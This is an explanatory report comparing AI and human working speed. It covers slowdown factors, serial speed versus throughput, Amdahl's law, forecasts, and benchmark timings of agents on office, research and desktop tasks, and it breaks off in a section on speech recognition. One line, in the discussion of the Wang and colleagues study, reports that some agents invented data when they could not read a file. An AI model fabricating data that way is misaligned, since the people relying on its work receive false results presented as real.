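# AI systems that run slower than real time, and how quickly networked hardware could speed them up

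## What does it mean for an AI to run slower than real time?

An AI system runs slower than real time when it takes longer than a person to do the same work, or when it can't keep up with the events it has to respond to. The question is whether the first AI systems with a given ability will be slow in either sense and, if so, how much and how soon more chips, better chips and better networks can speed them up.

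Most general-purpose AI systems today are built around a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. The model runs on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips, usually in a data centre, and a large one uses several chips at once. Its speed depends on its size, the chips it runs on, the links between them and how many users share them.

Researchers differ on whether speed belongs in a definition of machine intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten cognitive faculties on which to compare AI with people. It leaves speed out of the ten because speed depends partly on hardware and networks, but recommends measuring it across all of them, since a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is likely to be much more useful than one that needs six hours. The paper traces the term "artificial general intelligence"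 to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, whose definition required systems to "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". A machine with every human ability at a hundredth of human speed would not meet Gubrud's definition, but it could match people on the ten faculties if the tests were untimed.

### Three meanings of "real time"

The phrase has its most exact meaning in simulation. A simulation runs in real time if one second of computing covers one second of the process it models. Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, simulated the network below a square millimetre of cortex, about 80,000 neurons with 300 million connections, and divided the time on the wall clock by the biological time. That ratio is a slowdown factor. In general:

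slowdown factor = time the system takes ÷ time the person, or the simulated process, takes

A ratio above 1 means slower than real time. The review *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons* describes a 2004 simulation of about a million neurons that took about 30 minutes on 120 processors to simulate one biological second, a slowdown factor of 1,800. Kurth and colleagues reached a factor of 0.59. They call this "sub-realtime", a term that is easy to misread. In brain-simulation papers it means faster than real time, because "sub" refers to the ratio.

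An AI system that does office work or research is naturally compared with a person doing the same task, since it has no simulated process to keep up with. This comparison is less precise. An expert and a beginner may differ fivefold on the same job, so a slowdown factor means little unless the reader knows whose time is the baseline. A person also works perhaps 40 of the 168 hours in a week, while a machine can run through all of them, so a system with a slowdown factor of 4 can finish a 40-hour job in 160 hours, still within the week.

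A third requirement, for a conversation partner, a car or a robot, is to meet deadlines. *Bandwidth Constraints to Using Video and Other Rich Media in Behavior Change Websites* cites the limits that the usability expert Jakob Nielsen recommended for web pages: users feel that a system is responsive if it reacts within 0.1 second, and a delay of more than 1 second interrupts their flow of thought. At 100 km/h a car covers 28 metres in a second, so a driving system that correctly identifies a pedestrian two seconds late has failed. Each response has to arrive in time, whatever the system's average speed. A language model that takes ten minutes to write a report that would take a person a day is still too slow for ordinary conversation if it pauses for three seconds before every reply.

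In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) argues that speeding up an agent's environment has the same effect as slowing down the agent. More therefore happens between a slow system's actions, and the system can do less computation per event. If the environment doesn't change while the system works, as with a mathematical proof or a chess game without a clock, slowness only makes the task take longer.

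### Serial speed and throughput

A language model handles text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. One run of the model from input to output, called a forward pass, normally produces one token. The model then adds that token to its input and runs again. Each pass needs the result of the one before, so the passes for a single answer have to happen one after another, however many chips are available. Serial speed is the rate of these passes, measured in tokens per second for one request.

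The same chips can advance many other requests during the same pass, because the requests do not depend on one another. Throughput is the total number of tokens generated per second across all of them. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Ege Erdil, 2024) estimated 50 sequential tokens per second for a typical large model of the time. If the operator serves 200 requests together at that rate, throughput is 10,000 tokens per second, but each user still gets only 50.

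The slowdown factor on a task depends on the system's serial speed, how many tokens it writes, and how long a person would take. A system that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning one after another, at 50 per second, takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. Its slowdown factor is about 1.7 if a person needs 20 minutes for the same problem, and about 0.07 if a person needs eight hours.

The two kinds of speed are easy to confuse because they are nearly the same in a person, who carries out one stream of work at a time. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews a century of measurements and concludes that the central stage of human thought is strictly serial. People with two competing tasks are delayed in performing the second, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. A developer with enough chips, however, can run a thousand copies of a model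 at once, so their combined output can be far greater than that of any single copy.

If each of the 1,000 copies works at a tenth of human speed, together they produce as much as 100 people. Given 1,000 separate jobs that each take a person one day, both groups finish in ten days. But the people complete their first 100 jobs on the first day, while the copies complete none until the tenth. If the work is instead a chain of dependent steps that takes a person one day, the copies need at least ten days. Hutter makes the same distinction for a population of simulated minds. Using extra computing power to add more individuals doesn't speed up any of them, although a larger society may still produce more inventions per year.

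Copies of a model that work together have to exchange data, and so do the parts of a model too large for one chip. Each computer in such a network is called a node, and in an AI data centre it often holds several chips. The bandwidth of a link between nodes is the amount of data it can move per second. Latency is the delay between sending something and its arrival, or between a request and its result. A lorry that carries 1,000 hard disks of 20 terabytes each on a ten-hour drive has a bandwidth of about 550 gigabytes per second and a latency of ten hours. For serial work, latency is usually the bigger problem. If every token has to wait for messages between machines, the delay recurs at every step, and more bandwidth does not remove it.

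### Amdahl's law

How much extra processors can help with one fixed task is an old problem in computing, and the standard answer goes back to the computer architect Gene Amdahl in 1967. Let *s* be the share of the running time on one processor that goes on steps that must happen in sequence. Spread the rest evenly over *n* processors. The sequential part takes as long as before and the rest takes 1/*n* of its former time, so

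speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

A ten-hour job that includes one hour of strictly sequential work has *s* = 0.1. Ten processors cut it to 1.9 hours, a speed-up of 5.3. A hundred cut it to 1.09 hours, and a thousand to just over one hour, a speed-up of 9.9. Adding more processors can never bring it below one hour. If a person does this job in half an hour, the system starts with a slowdown factor of 20, and unlimited processors would reduce that to 2. Reducing it further requires faster processors or a method with fewer sequential steps.

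Amdahl's law leaves out the time processors spend communicating. Each added processor usually means more messages, and past some point their delay can outweigh the time saved. The law also doesn't allow for speed rising faster than the number of cores, but this sometimes happened when Kurth and colleagues used more of the cores within a single processor. Their results suggest that cache, the small, fast memory on the chip, is important. When they went from one computer to two, the slowdown factor fell only from 0.7 to 0.59, a 19% gain in speed.

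### How fast people are

A first way to gauge an AI's serial speed is to compare it with how fast people read, speak, type and listen. The best-supported human rate is for silent reading, where Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Zheng and Meister's speech rate is the recommended pace for narrating an instructional presentation, and their typing rate is that of an advanced typist. Erdil's rougher guess is that someone typing quickly produces about one word per second. *A Lingering Question Addressed*, which compares reading and listening rates, cites studies showing that people can follow speech faster than speakers normally talk. The token column below assumes three quarters of a word per token.

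| Activity | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick typing | about 60 | 1.3 | Erdil |
| Advanced typing | 120 | 2.7 | Zheng and Meister |
| Narration | 160 | 3.6 | Zheng and Meister |
| Silent reading, non-fiction | 238 | 5.3 | Brysbaert |
| Silent reading, fiction | 260 | 5.8 | Brysbaert |
| Listening with good comprehension | up to 275 | up to 6.1 | *A Lingering Question Addressed* |

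A model that writes ten tokens per second produces text faster than the average person reads. It may still be slower than a person at the task, because it may write thousands of tokens of working before the first word of its answer. Word counts also leave out a person's silent thought between sentences.

Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour as a whole runs at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In their example, an advanced typist strikes ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. They calculate similar rates for very different activities: 11.8 bits per second for a record-holding speedcuber who inspects a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded, 4.9 for a memory champion who learns binary digits, and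 10 for a professional player of the video game StarCraft. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives the range across studies as roughly 5 to 20 bits per second. At the typist's rate of information per word, 10 bits per second corresponds to 2.7 tokens per second.

The figure of 10 bits per second depends heavily on what one counts. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes per second. In typing, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard the key is pressed does not. Zheng and Meister's own table also lists reading at 28 to 45 bits per second and speech at 39, probably because those estimates subtract less of the predictability of language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports an objection by Sauerbrei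 and Pruszynski that 10 bits per second fits deliberate thought but leaves out the unconscious control of movement. The figure is therefore a reasonable yardstick for desk work but a poor one for manual work or for a robot that has to keep its balance, since both depend on that control.

### Clock rates and firing rates

Some arguments that AI will think vastly faster than people start from the hardware instead. A GPU's clock ticks about a billion times per second, while neurons typically fire 1 to 100 times per second, a ratio of at least ten million. The discussion under Erdil's post traces the argument to a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson.

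Erdil objects that no useful piece of a model's work fits into one tick. On an A100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia released in 2020, an access to the nearest cache takes about 30 ticks and an access to the next one takes 200 to 350. Multiplying two matrices, the basic operation of a neural network, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and about 100 microseconds if the chip is to work near its rated capacity. A typical large model has around 100 layers with at least two such multiplications each, all in sequence. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds per forward pass, which gives the 50 tokens per second. One token therefore takes some 20 million ticks. Erdil describes the resulting speed as not far from human reading speed. By Brysbaert's average, it is about nine times reading speed, far less than ten million times.

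The limit of 50 tokens per second assumes that operators want to keep their chips busy. If each of the 200 multiplications took 4.5 microseconds, together they would take 0.9 milliseconds. The limit would then rise to about 1,100 tokens per second, but most of the chips' capacity would go unused. (Reading the model's weights from memory sets a further limit, which this calculation leaves out.) Operators therefore give up some serial speed in exchange for higher throughput and lower cost.

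Erdil prefers to compare total computation. He estimates that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second on 20 watts, roughly as many as Nvidia's later H100 chip does on 700 watts. A forward pass of a large model at the time took 10^11 to 10^12 operations, so that much computation could produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. He concludes that the models of 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense and were only much better at working in parallel. A commenter objected that the brain figure describes the brain's internal activity, and that some other process might reach the same results with far fewer operations. That seems right, and it weakens the comparison.

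In one reply in the thread, an engineer who works on AI chips imagined a machine with a separate multiplier for every connection in the network. For a model with 175 billion connections, this would take about 310,000 times the silicon of one H100, and the engineer expected it to run one to two million times faster than the brain. The counter-argument was that a single chip with 10^15 multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and the time light needs to cross a kilometre would limit its clock to about 300 kilohertz. Splitting the machine into many small chips keeps the clocks fast, but the delay between chips then adds to the time per token.

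A better reply is based on power density. A desktop processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre, which for silicon one millimetre thick is 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre. The brain manages about 0.01. Chips already run close to their physical limits and brains do not, so once silicon can carry out whatever computation thought requires, engineers could run it at a far higher power density and, by default, at a far higher serial speed. The 100,000-fold gap is an overestimate because it counts bare silicon without any cooling equipment. Part of it also reflects inefficiency. By Erdil's figures, an H100 draws 35 times the power of a brain for the same arithmetic, which leaves a factor of about 3,000. Designers can use that for parallel work as easily as for serial speed. The argument still holds for the eventual maximum speed, and Erdil himself accepts that AI can think faster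 than people. But it can't be used to estimate how fast the first system able to do a given job will run, because that depends on how many steps the job takes with the methods available at the time.

Another participant proposed comparing only how long two systems take on tasks both can solve, which amounts to using the slowdown factor. The participant estimated that the language models of the time were 10 to 100 times faster than people on this measure, but warned that systems that use long searches to solve harder problems might become slower than people again on those problems, while staying faster on easy ones.

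## Are the first capable AI systems slower than people?

By late 2026 the best AI agents finish many software, research and office tasks sooner than a person would. An agent is a model that repeatedly takes an action, such as a click or a command, looks at the result and decides what to do next. Agents are still slower at actions that take a person a few seconds, such as setting a slider on a web page, and at anything that needs a response within a tenth of a second. In 2025 they were much further behind people on desktop work. One agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, which *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) estimates would take a beginner under 30 seconds.

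### Why a new ability might arrive slow

If more computing power makes models more capable, the first developer to reach a given ability is likely to be one that spends nearly all it can afford on a very large system. Better chips and methods later let developers reach the same ability with smaller budgets. On one version of this view, the first human-level AI runs at about human speed on a machine that costs over $10 million, then speeds up over years as hardware improves. This prediction assumes that hardware is what limits progress. If the limit is instead an undiscovered algorithm, and powerful chips are already plentiful when someone finds it, the first system could run hundreds of times faster than a person from the start.

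Large models are slower than small ones on the same chips because the chips have to read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory on every forward pass. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model whose trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips can move 576 terabytes per second, so reading the weights once takes at least 0.9 milliseconds. A model ten times as large would need at least 9 milliseconds on the same rack, which would limit it to about 115 passes per second.

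The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt published tests in 2023 of how a model's size affects its speed. On a single A100 chip, an open model with 70 million weights produced about 530 tokens per second, and one with 12 billion weights produced about 30. The second model was 170 times as large and 18 times slower. In that family of models, multiplying the size by *k* divided the speed by roughly *k*^0.6.

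By this rule, a model slows down by a much smaller factor than its training budget grows. Under the scaling law that Steinhardt used, the best model size grows with the square root of the training budget, because the rest goes to training on more data. A budget 100 times as large gives a model ten times as large, which would run at about a quarter of the speed on the same chips. A few years of chip improvements could make up for that.

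Long chains of reasoning can take far longer, since a problem that needs 100 times as many tokens takes 100 times as long at the same serial speed. Early chess programs were similarly slower than strong human players because they searched through so many moves. If the first systems able to do independent research need that kind of search, they may do research slowly. If they need little more than a model's normal output, they will probably be much faster than human researchers from the start, just as models already write a page of text much faster than people do.

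### The training-time argument

The best-known argument that the first capable AI systems will be fast is based on training time. If a system needs 20 years' worth of experience to reach adult ability, as a person does, and its developers train it in two years, it must take in experience at ten times human speed. Presumably it can go on working at that speed afterwards.

The two years come from a calculation about when to buy hardware. Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, and a developer with a fixed budget wants as much computing as possible done by a certain date. If the developer buys the machines *t* years before that date, the total computing is proportional to

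*t* × 2^(−*t*/1.5)

Buying later gets better machines for the same money but leaves less time to run them. The product is largest when *t* is about 2.2 years. On this argument, if developers have to try 100 variants of the system before one works, their hardware must be able to handle 1,000 times human experience, so they could run the successful variant at 1,000 times human speed.

Neither step holds if many copies gather the experience in parallel. Let *N* copies each run at *v* times human speed for *T* years. Together they gather *N* × *v* × *T* years of experience, so 20 years of experience in two years requires only that

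*N* × *v* = 20 / 2 = 10

One copy running at ten times human speed meets this condition, and so do 100 copies running at a tenth of human speed (a slowdown factor of 10). The 100 variants could also have trained in parallel. The argument therefore determines the developer's total throughput but not the serial speed of each copy. Even the throughput is uncertain, since a person sleeps for about a third of those 20 years and may not need all of the remaining time.

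Developers do train language models in parallel. A single training step commonly processes millions of tokens at once, and all copies of the model then receive the same update. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, is a good test of the argument. Steinhardt guessed that the computing power used to train it could have run it for about 130,000 years of work at human pace. That is enough to run a very large number of copies at once, but each copy, by his measurements, wrote at roughly the speed of human thought.

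Part of the argument survives for skills that take a long time to exercise. Suppose developers train a system on projects that take a person one month, and the system has to learn from one round of projects before it starts the next. More copies allow more projects in each round, but they don't shorten any project. If *L* is the time a person needs for one project, *R* the number of rounds and *T* the time available for training, then

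slowdown factor ≤ *T* / (*R* × *L*)

With 100 training rounds in a year, each round can last at most 3.65 days, so the system must do a month's project in less than four days, a slowdown factor of about 0.12. These numbers are only illustrative, and the limit doesn't apply if the system can learn on short projects and carry the skill over to long ones. But the limit is a reason to expect that a system trained directly on very long tasks will be faster at them than people, since its developers could hardly have trained a slower one.

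*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* makes a simpler argument, that human-level AI need not run at human speed. It starts from a 2025 demonstration in which a Llama model with 70 billion weights wrote 1,500 tokens per second on specialised chips, about 280 times average reading speed. The essay lists many ways to go faster, including terser reasoning and programming languages that need fewer tokens. Like the argument from power density, this one is about how fast AI could eventually become. The demonstration is weak evidence about the speed of the first system with a new ability, because the Llama model was well behind the most capable models of 2025.

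### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

Steinhardt's speed tests were part of a forecast of large models in 2030. He expected them to process words at 5 times human speed, with a 25th percentile of 0.5 times and a 75th percentile of 20 times.

He estimated the human rate at 380 words per minute, a figure from research on inner speech, and converted it to 500 tokens per minute. To measure the models, he asked GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 to count up from one and stopped them at different points between 100 and 1,900 tokens. He then fitted a line to the times to exclude the delay before the first token. In April 2023 GPT-4, the first model with its abilities, produced 493 tokens per minute, almost exactly his estimate for people. The less capable GPT-3.5 was about three times faster.

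To project from there to 2030, Steinhardt weighed the growth of models, which slows them down, against better chips, better software and the demand for models that write faster than people read. After more than ten hours with the data, he was still very unsure which effect would be larger. He settled on 5 times human speed, partly because users would gain little from more. The estimate assumes that operators run their chips for maximum throughput, and he thought they could reach much higher speeds by giving up some throughput.

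The human baseline is the weakest part of the forecast. People think in flashes of a few words, and the figure of 380 words per minute counts only those words. Expanding the flashes into full sentences raises the figure from the same research to about 4,200 words per minute, which lowers Steinhardt's median forecast from 5 times human speed to 0.45 times. He also warned that models are wordy, so a word from a model accomplishes less than a word in a person's head.

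By Steinhardt's baseline, models reached his range years early. *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (MEO Advisors, 2026), using measurements by the testing company Artificial Analysis, lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 222 tokens per second and xAI's Grok 4.3 at 212 in June 2026, which are 27 and 25 times Steinhardt's human rate. Despite the word "throughput" in the title, these figures are output speeds for one request. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion weights, writes about 78 tokens per second, or 9 times the human rate. Epoch AI assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens per second, about 4 times the human rate.

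The fastest models are still not the most capable ones. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, Mercury 2 is the fastest, at 939 tokens per second, and none of the four fastest models is among the four that score highest for intelligence. But a new flagship isn't necessarily slower than the last one. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic claims that Claude Fable 5.2, its top model since November 2026, writes up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 and costs less.

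Serving more users at once raises a rack's total output but slows the responses each user gets. Epoch AI has calculated that for a rack serving Kimi K2.6, with 8,000 tokens of input per request, total output stops rising at about 870 simultaneous users. Adding more users only slows responses further. Epoch AI also estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. If that continues, speed will become more expensive for anyone who wants the most capable models.

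### Time on software, research and office tasks

Finding out whether an agent finishes a job before a person does requires timing both on tasks that both can do, as a commenter on Erdil's post proposed. One reply was that by this logic a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4, which makes the comparison useless as a measure of general thinking speed. Using the hardest tasks that both can do avoids this problem. To learn whether AI will speed up research, for example, one would time both on research.

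METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, has timed skilled people on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its main measure, the time horizon, is how long people take on tasks that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, mainly because they take fewer actions, since they often write a program in one go and have to look up less. METR does not publish exact times, because they vary greatly with the provider and the set-up.

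The people METR timed were experienced professionals, but they were new to each project, as a freelancer would be. METR thinks its human times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the work. Compared with someone working on their own project, an agent would have a higher slowdown factor and might lose some of its advantage.

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared people and agents on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They hired three professionals for each task, 48 in all, and gave the same tasks to four agent set-ups. The agents needed 88.3 to 96.6% less time than the average person, a slowdown factor between 0.03 and 0.12. They were faster mostly because they wrote programs, even for design work that people did by hand and by eye.

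The agents' work was also worse. Some agents invented data when they could not read a file, so their speed on those tasks is not comparable with a person's. An agent can also produce a draft ten times faster than a person and still lengthen the job. Professionals in the study who handed whole parts of their work to AI tools became 17.7% slower, largely because they had to verify and debug the results. Those who used AI for help within their usual way of working became 24.3% more efficient.

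*NeuDiff Agent* (2026) gives a timed example from scientific work, the analysis of neutron-scattering data from a crystal. The manual workflow took 435 minutes. With an agent built on Gemini 3.0 Pro, it took an average of 86.5 minutes over five runs, and with a smaller open model it took 94.4 minutes, so the slowdown factor was about 0.2 for both. These times include the user's decisions and the waits for software. Most of the gain came from automatic checks that caught mistakes before they affected later steps, which explains why the choice of model made so little difference. The comparison covers only one kind of analysis and one manual reference run.

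### Agents that operate a computer

Agents that use a mouse and keyboard offer the clearest before-and-after comparison, because researchers have timed them on the same benchmark, OSWorld, since 2025. It has 369 short tasks in ordinary desktop programs. The median task takes a person 112 seconds, according to *OS-Omni* (2026), and people get 72% of the tasks right.

Abhyankar and colleagues ran two leading open agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 of these tasks and recorded how long each part of the work took. To create a restricted user account, Agent S2 needed 50 steps and over 40 minutes, and GTA1 took almost twice as long. Calls to the large model took up 76 to 96% of the time, depending on the agent and the program. Taking screenshots and carrying out clicks took up only about 3% of the time in Agent S2 and 1% in GTA1.

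The calls were slow partly because the agents sent the whole history of screenshots and plans to the model at every step, so late steps could take three times as long as early ones. The leading agents also took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as the task needed. Even if a 12-minute job were cut by a factor of 4.3, it would still take nearly three minutes, over five times as long as a beginner would need.

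*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise in September 2026 with newer models and identical virtual machines. Timing ran from when the agent received its instruction until it finished or reached its limit. GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship, averaged 89.5 seconds per task at its low reasoning setting and scored 90.8%. Its slowdown factor relative to the human median is 0.8. This is a rough comparison because it compares an average for 50 selected tasks with a median for the full benchmark. Still, agents of this kind went from many times slower than people to faster than them in little more than a year.

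That result does not hold for every model. At its highest reasoning setting, Kimi K3, the successor to K2.6, matched Astra's score but took 4.4 times as long, several times the human median.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, covers longer work with 108 realistic workflows, such as an expense claim that involves receipts, bank records and email. They estimate that the median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Aggarwal and colleagues measured 914 seconds, or about 15 minutes, for GPT-6 Astra on a selection of these workflows, with a score of 75%. OpenAI reports about 40 minutes and a score of 72.6% for Astra, based on its own simulation of delays. It reports about 75 minutes and 65.7% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's slowdown factor is therefore between about 0.16 and 0.42.

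These factors overstate the agents' advantage, because the scores Aggarwal and colleagues measured include credit for unfinished work. The best model in the original tests of OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 54.8% with partial credit but fully completed only 20.6% of the workflows. A person who has to find and repair the missing part may lose much of the time saved.

### Where agents are still slower, and why

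Agents are slowest relative to people on very short tasks. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,910 tasks built around single elements of a web page, such as a date picker or a list that the user reorders by dragging. The human operator took 4.8 seconds per task on average, and the fastest combination of model and interface took 3.7 times as long. The comparison favors the human, because the operator did every task twice and the researchers kept the shorter time. But an agent has to capture the screen, send the image to a model, wait for an answer and act on it, and two or three such rounds can take longer than a person needs for the whole task.

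In *OSExpert* (2026), the agents took 5 to 50 times as long as human experts, who averaged between 11 and 48 seconds depending on the group of tasks. One of the agents, OpenAI's older Computer-Use-Preview, ran for four to six minutes and completed almost none of the tasks. Its ratio therefore measures how long it took to fail, not how much more slowly it did the work.

The next table lists the main comparisons in order of how long a person takes.

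| Task | Person's time | Slowdown factor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single elements of a web page, 2026 | 4.8 s | 3.7 at best | Guan and colleagues |
| Expert use of desktop software, 2026 | 11–48 s | 5–50 | *OSExpert* |
| Changing line spacing, 2025 | under 30 s | over 24 | Abhyankar and colleagues |
| OSWorld tasks, GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 112 s | 0.8 | Aggarwal and colleagues; *OS-Omni* |
| OSWorld 2.0 workflows, GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | about 1.6 h | 0.16–0.42 | Aggarwal and colleagues; OpenAI; *OSWorld 2.0* |
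| Crystal analysis with an agent, 2026 | 7.25 h | 0.2 | *NeuDiff Agent* |

The factor falls as the tasks get longer, partly because older models did the short tasks in the table. Task length also matters in itself. A model call takes several seconds however simple the action is. But on long tasks people spend much of their time reading, writing and looking things up, which a model does quickly. An agent can also often replace hundreds of clicks with one short program.

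Aggarwal and colleagues tested what makes an agent fast by speeding up its virtual machine, so that screenshots came back in 2 to 28 milliseconds instead of 2 to 3 seconds. The time Astra's tasks spent waiting for the computer fell from 12.7 seconds, about a seventh of the total, to 0.3 seconds. But the total rose from 89.5 to 99 seconds. The agent had learned to work with the delay, and screenshots now arrived before programs had finished opening their menus, so it often had to look again.

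The number of rounds mattered more. Astra usually issues several actions in one response and finished an average OSWorld task in about six rounds. When the researchers limited it to one action per response at its highest reasoning setting, its time rose from 127 to 183 seconds with no change in score. The fastest agents wrote fewer tokens per task, and their speed did not come from writing each token faster. Astra wrote about 1,600 tokens per task at its low setting.

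More reasoning can slow an agent down or speed it up. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the same on OSWorld at its low and medium reasoning settings, but took 127 seconds at low and 250 at medium. The older Gemini 3 Flash Preview was faster at medium. At low, it wrote fewer tokens but kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations, and took 56 steps and 492 seconds. At medium, it wrote over twice as many tokens but took 33 steps and 268 seconds, and scored far higher. A long chain of reasoning can therefore save time when the alternative is trial and error, contrary to an assumption behind the argument that the first capable systems will be slow.

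People also wait for their tools. In *OS-Omni*, human testers needed 207 seconds for an average Android task with 46 steps, but 165 seconds for a macOS task with 89 steps. Slow programs and checking results accounted for much of the difference. These delays will make up a larger share of the total time as models get faster, as the sequential steps do in Amdahl's law.

Working with an agent can also be slow. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes a web-browsing study in which the agent was active for an average of 93 seconds per task and the user for 24. When asked whether they had finished sooner than they would have alone, users gave an average answer close to neutral.

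### Conversations, games and robots

In all of these tasks the computer waits for the agent. Conversation requires quicker responses, and the large models of 2025 were slower at it than people. *Ultra Instinct*, an essay from the robot maker 1X, puts the delay before a large chat model's first token at about 0.5 seconds, and that of voice assistants at 0.5 to 1 second after the user stops speaking. People in conversation react to each other every 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. A voice assistant is therefore between 2.5 and 10 times too slow for natural turn-taking, even if it can compose a sentence much faster than anyone could say it. In 2026 the shortest delay on Artificial Analysis's list was 0.35 seconds, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model. That is within Nielsen's one-second limit but over his 0.1-second limit.

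Serial speed does little to reduce this delay. A model has to process its entire input before it can write its first token, and a natural conversation partner would need a lot of input, including the conversation so far, tones of voice and facial expressions. *Ultra Instinct* concludes that such an assistant needs to react quickly while remembering a long conversation, and that no 2025 model could do both and also think hard about an answer.

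Desktop agents have the same problem when the screen changes by itself. GPT-6 Astra takes about 90 seconds and six rounds per task, so it sees the screen roughly every 15 seconds and misses anything that appears and disappears in between. Some workflows in OSWorld 2.0 test for this. In others, a new email or chat message arrives while the agent is working, and the agents tested often missed these messages. That failure has less to do with speed, since the message stays in the inbox and the agent only has to check again.

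Small specialised systems can react much faster than people. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's player for the video game StarCraft, as an AI that could control its units so quickly that it won by speed rather than strategy. Researchers limit the speed of such players to make the contest fair. But AlphaStar was built for one game, and a general model that needs a third of a second to begin its answer could not play that way.

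Robots have stricter deadlines than chat assistants. *Ultra Instinct* estimates that people decide about ten times per second where to look and where to put their hands and feet. A robot that sent each decision to a large model with a delay of 0.5 seconds would be five times too slow. It could still do useful work if the job allowed pauses, or if a smaller, faster controller handled the movements between the large model's decisions. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The article does not give the time per part, so it is unclear whether the robot keeps up with a human worker.

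## How long did earlier slow systems take to reach real time?

In 1997 it took a supercomputer to beat the world chess champion, and by 2006 a desktop computer could do it. A simulation of a small piece of cortex went from several minutes per simulated second to real time in five years. Simulations the size of a human brain are taking longer to reach real time, and one in 2023 still needed 65 seconds per simulated second. The piece of cortex stayed the same size while computers improved, whereas researchers working on whole brains used much of the improvement to simulate more neurons.

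### Chess

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, had 480 purpose-built chess chips and examined about 200 million positions per second. Programs on ordinary computers were then rated around 2,400 to 2,500 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength based on game results. Kasparov was rated about 2,800.

A chess program plays better when it has longer to search, so the rating gap implies a rough slowdown factor. By a common rule of thumb for programs of that period, doubling the thinking time adds 50 to 70 points. A desktop program would have needed between four and eight doublings to gain 300 to 400 points, or roughly 20 to 250 times as long per move as Kasparov.

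This calculation gives the program more time but not the human. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, strong humans study a few promising lines deeply, while the number of positions a program has to search grows exponentially with depth. Extra time could therefore help the human more than the program. A desktop computer with 16 megabytes of memory might also have been unable to store the results of a very long search. So although the desktop programs of 1997 were slow as measured by the slowdown factor, they wouldn't necessarily have won a slower match.

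In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on a computer with two ordinary Intel processors, beat the reigning champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2. It examined about 8 million positions per second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's rate. Three years later Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9.5 points out of 10 while examining fewer than 20,000 positions per second. Its opponents were well below Kasparov's level, so the result doesn't prove that the phone had caught up with Deep Blue. But it played at grandmaster strength while searching 10,000 times fewer positions per second than Deep Blue, which only better software can explain. Programs had become much better at judging positions and ignoring bad moves.

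If the 20- to 250-fold desktop slowdown disappeared over nine years, speed improved tenfold every four to seven years. The true rate may have been faster, because desktop programs could have reached champion level before the 2006 match.

Current AI systems that solve problems by trying many approaches could improve in the same way, by learning which approaches to skip. The hardware gains are less likely to repeat. Desktop processors went from a few hundred megahertz in 1997 to about 3 gigahertz in 2006, which sped up every program without changing it, but clock rates have risen little since. A chess program also fits on one computer, so its developers never had to wait for a network.

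### Speech recognition

Speech researchers measure slowdown by the real-time factor, which is processing time divided by the length of the recording. In the late 1990s, the most accurate systems for transcribing news broadcasts ran much slower than real time. The US government's 1998 evaluation of such systems had a separate category for those that finished within ten times the length of the audio.

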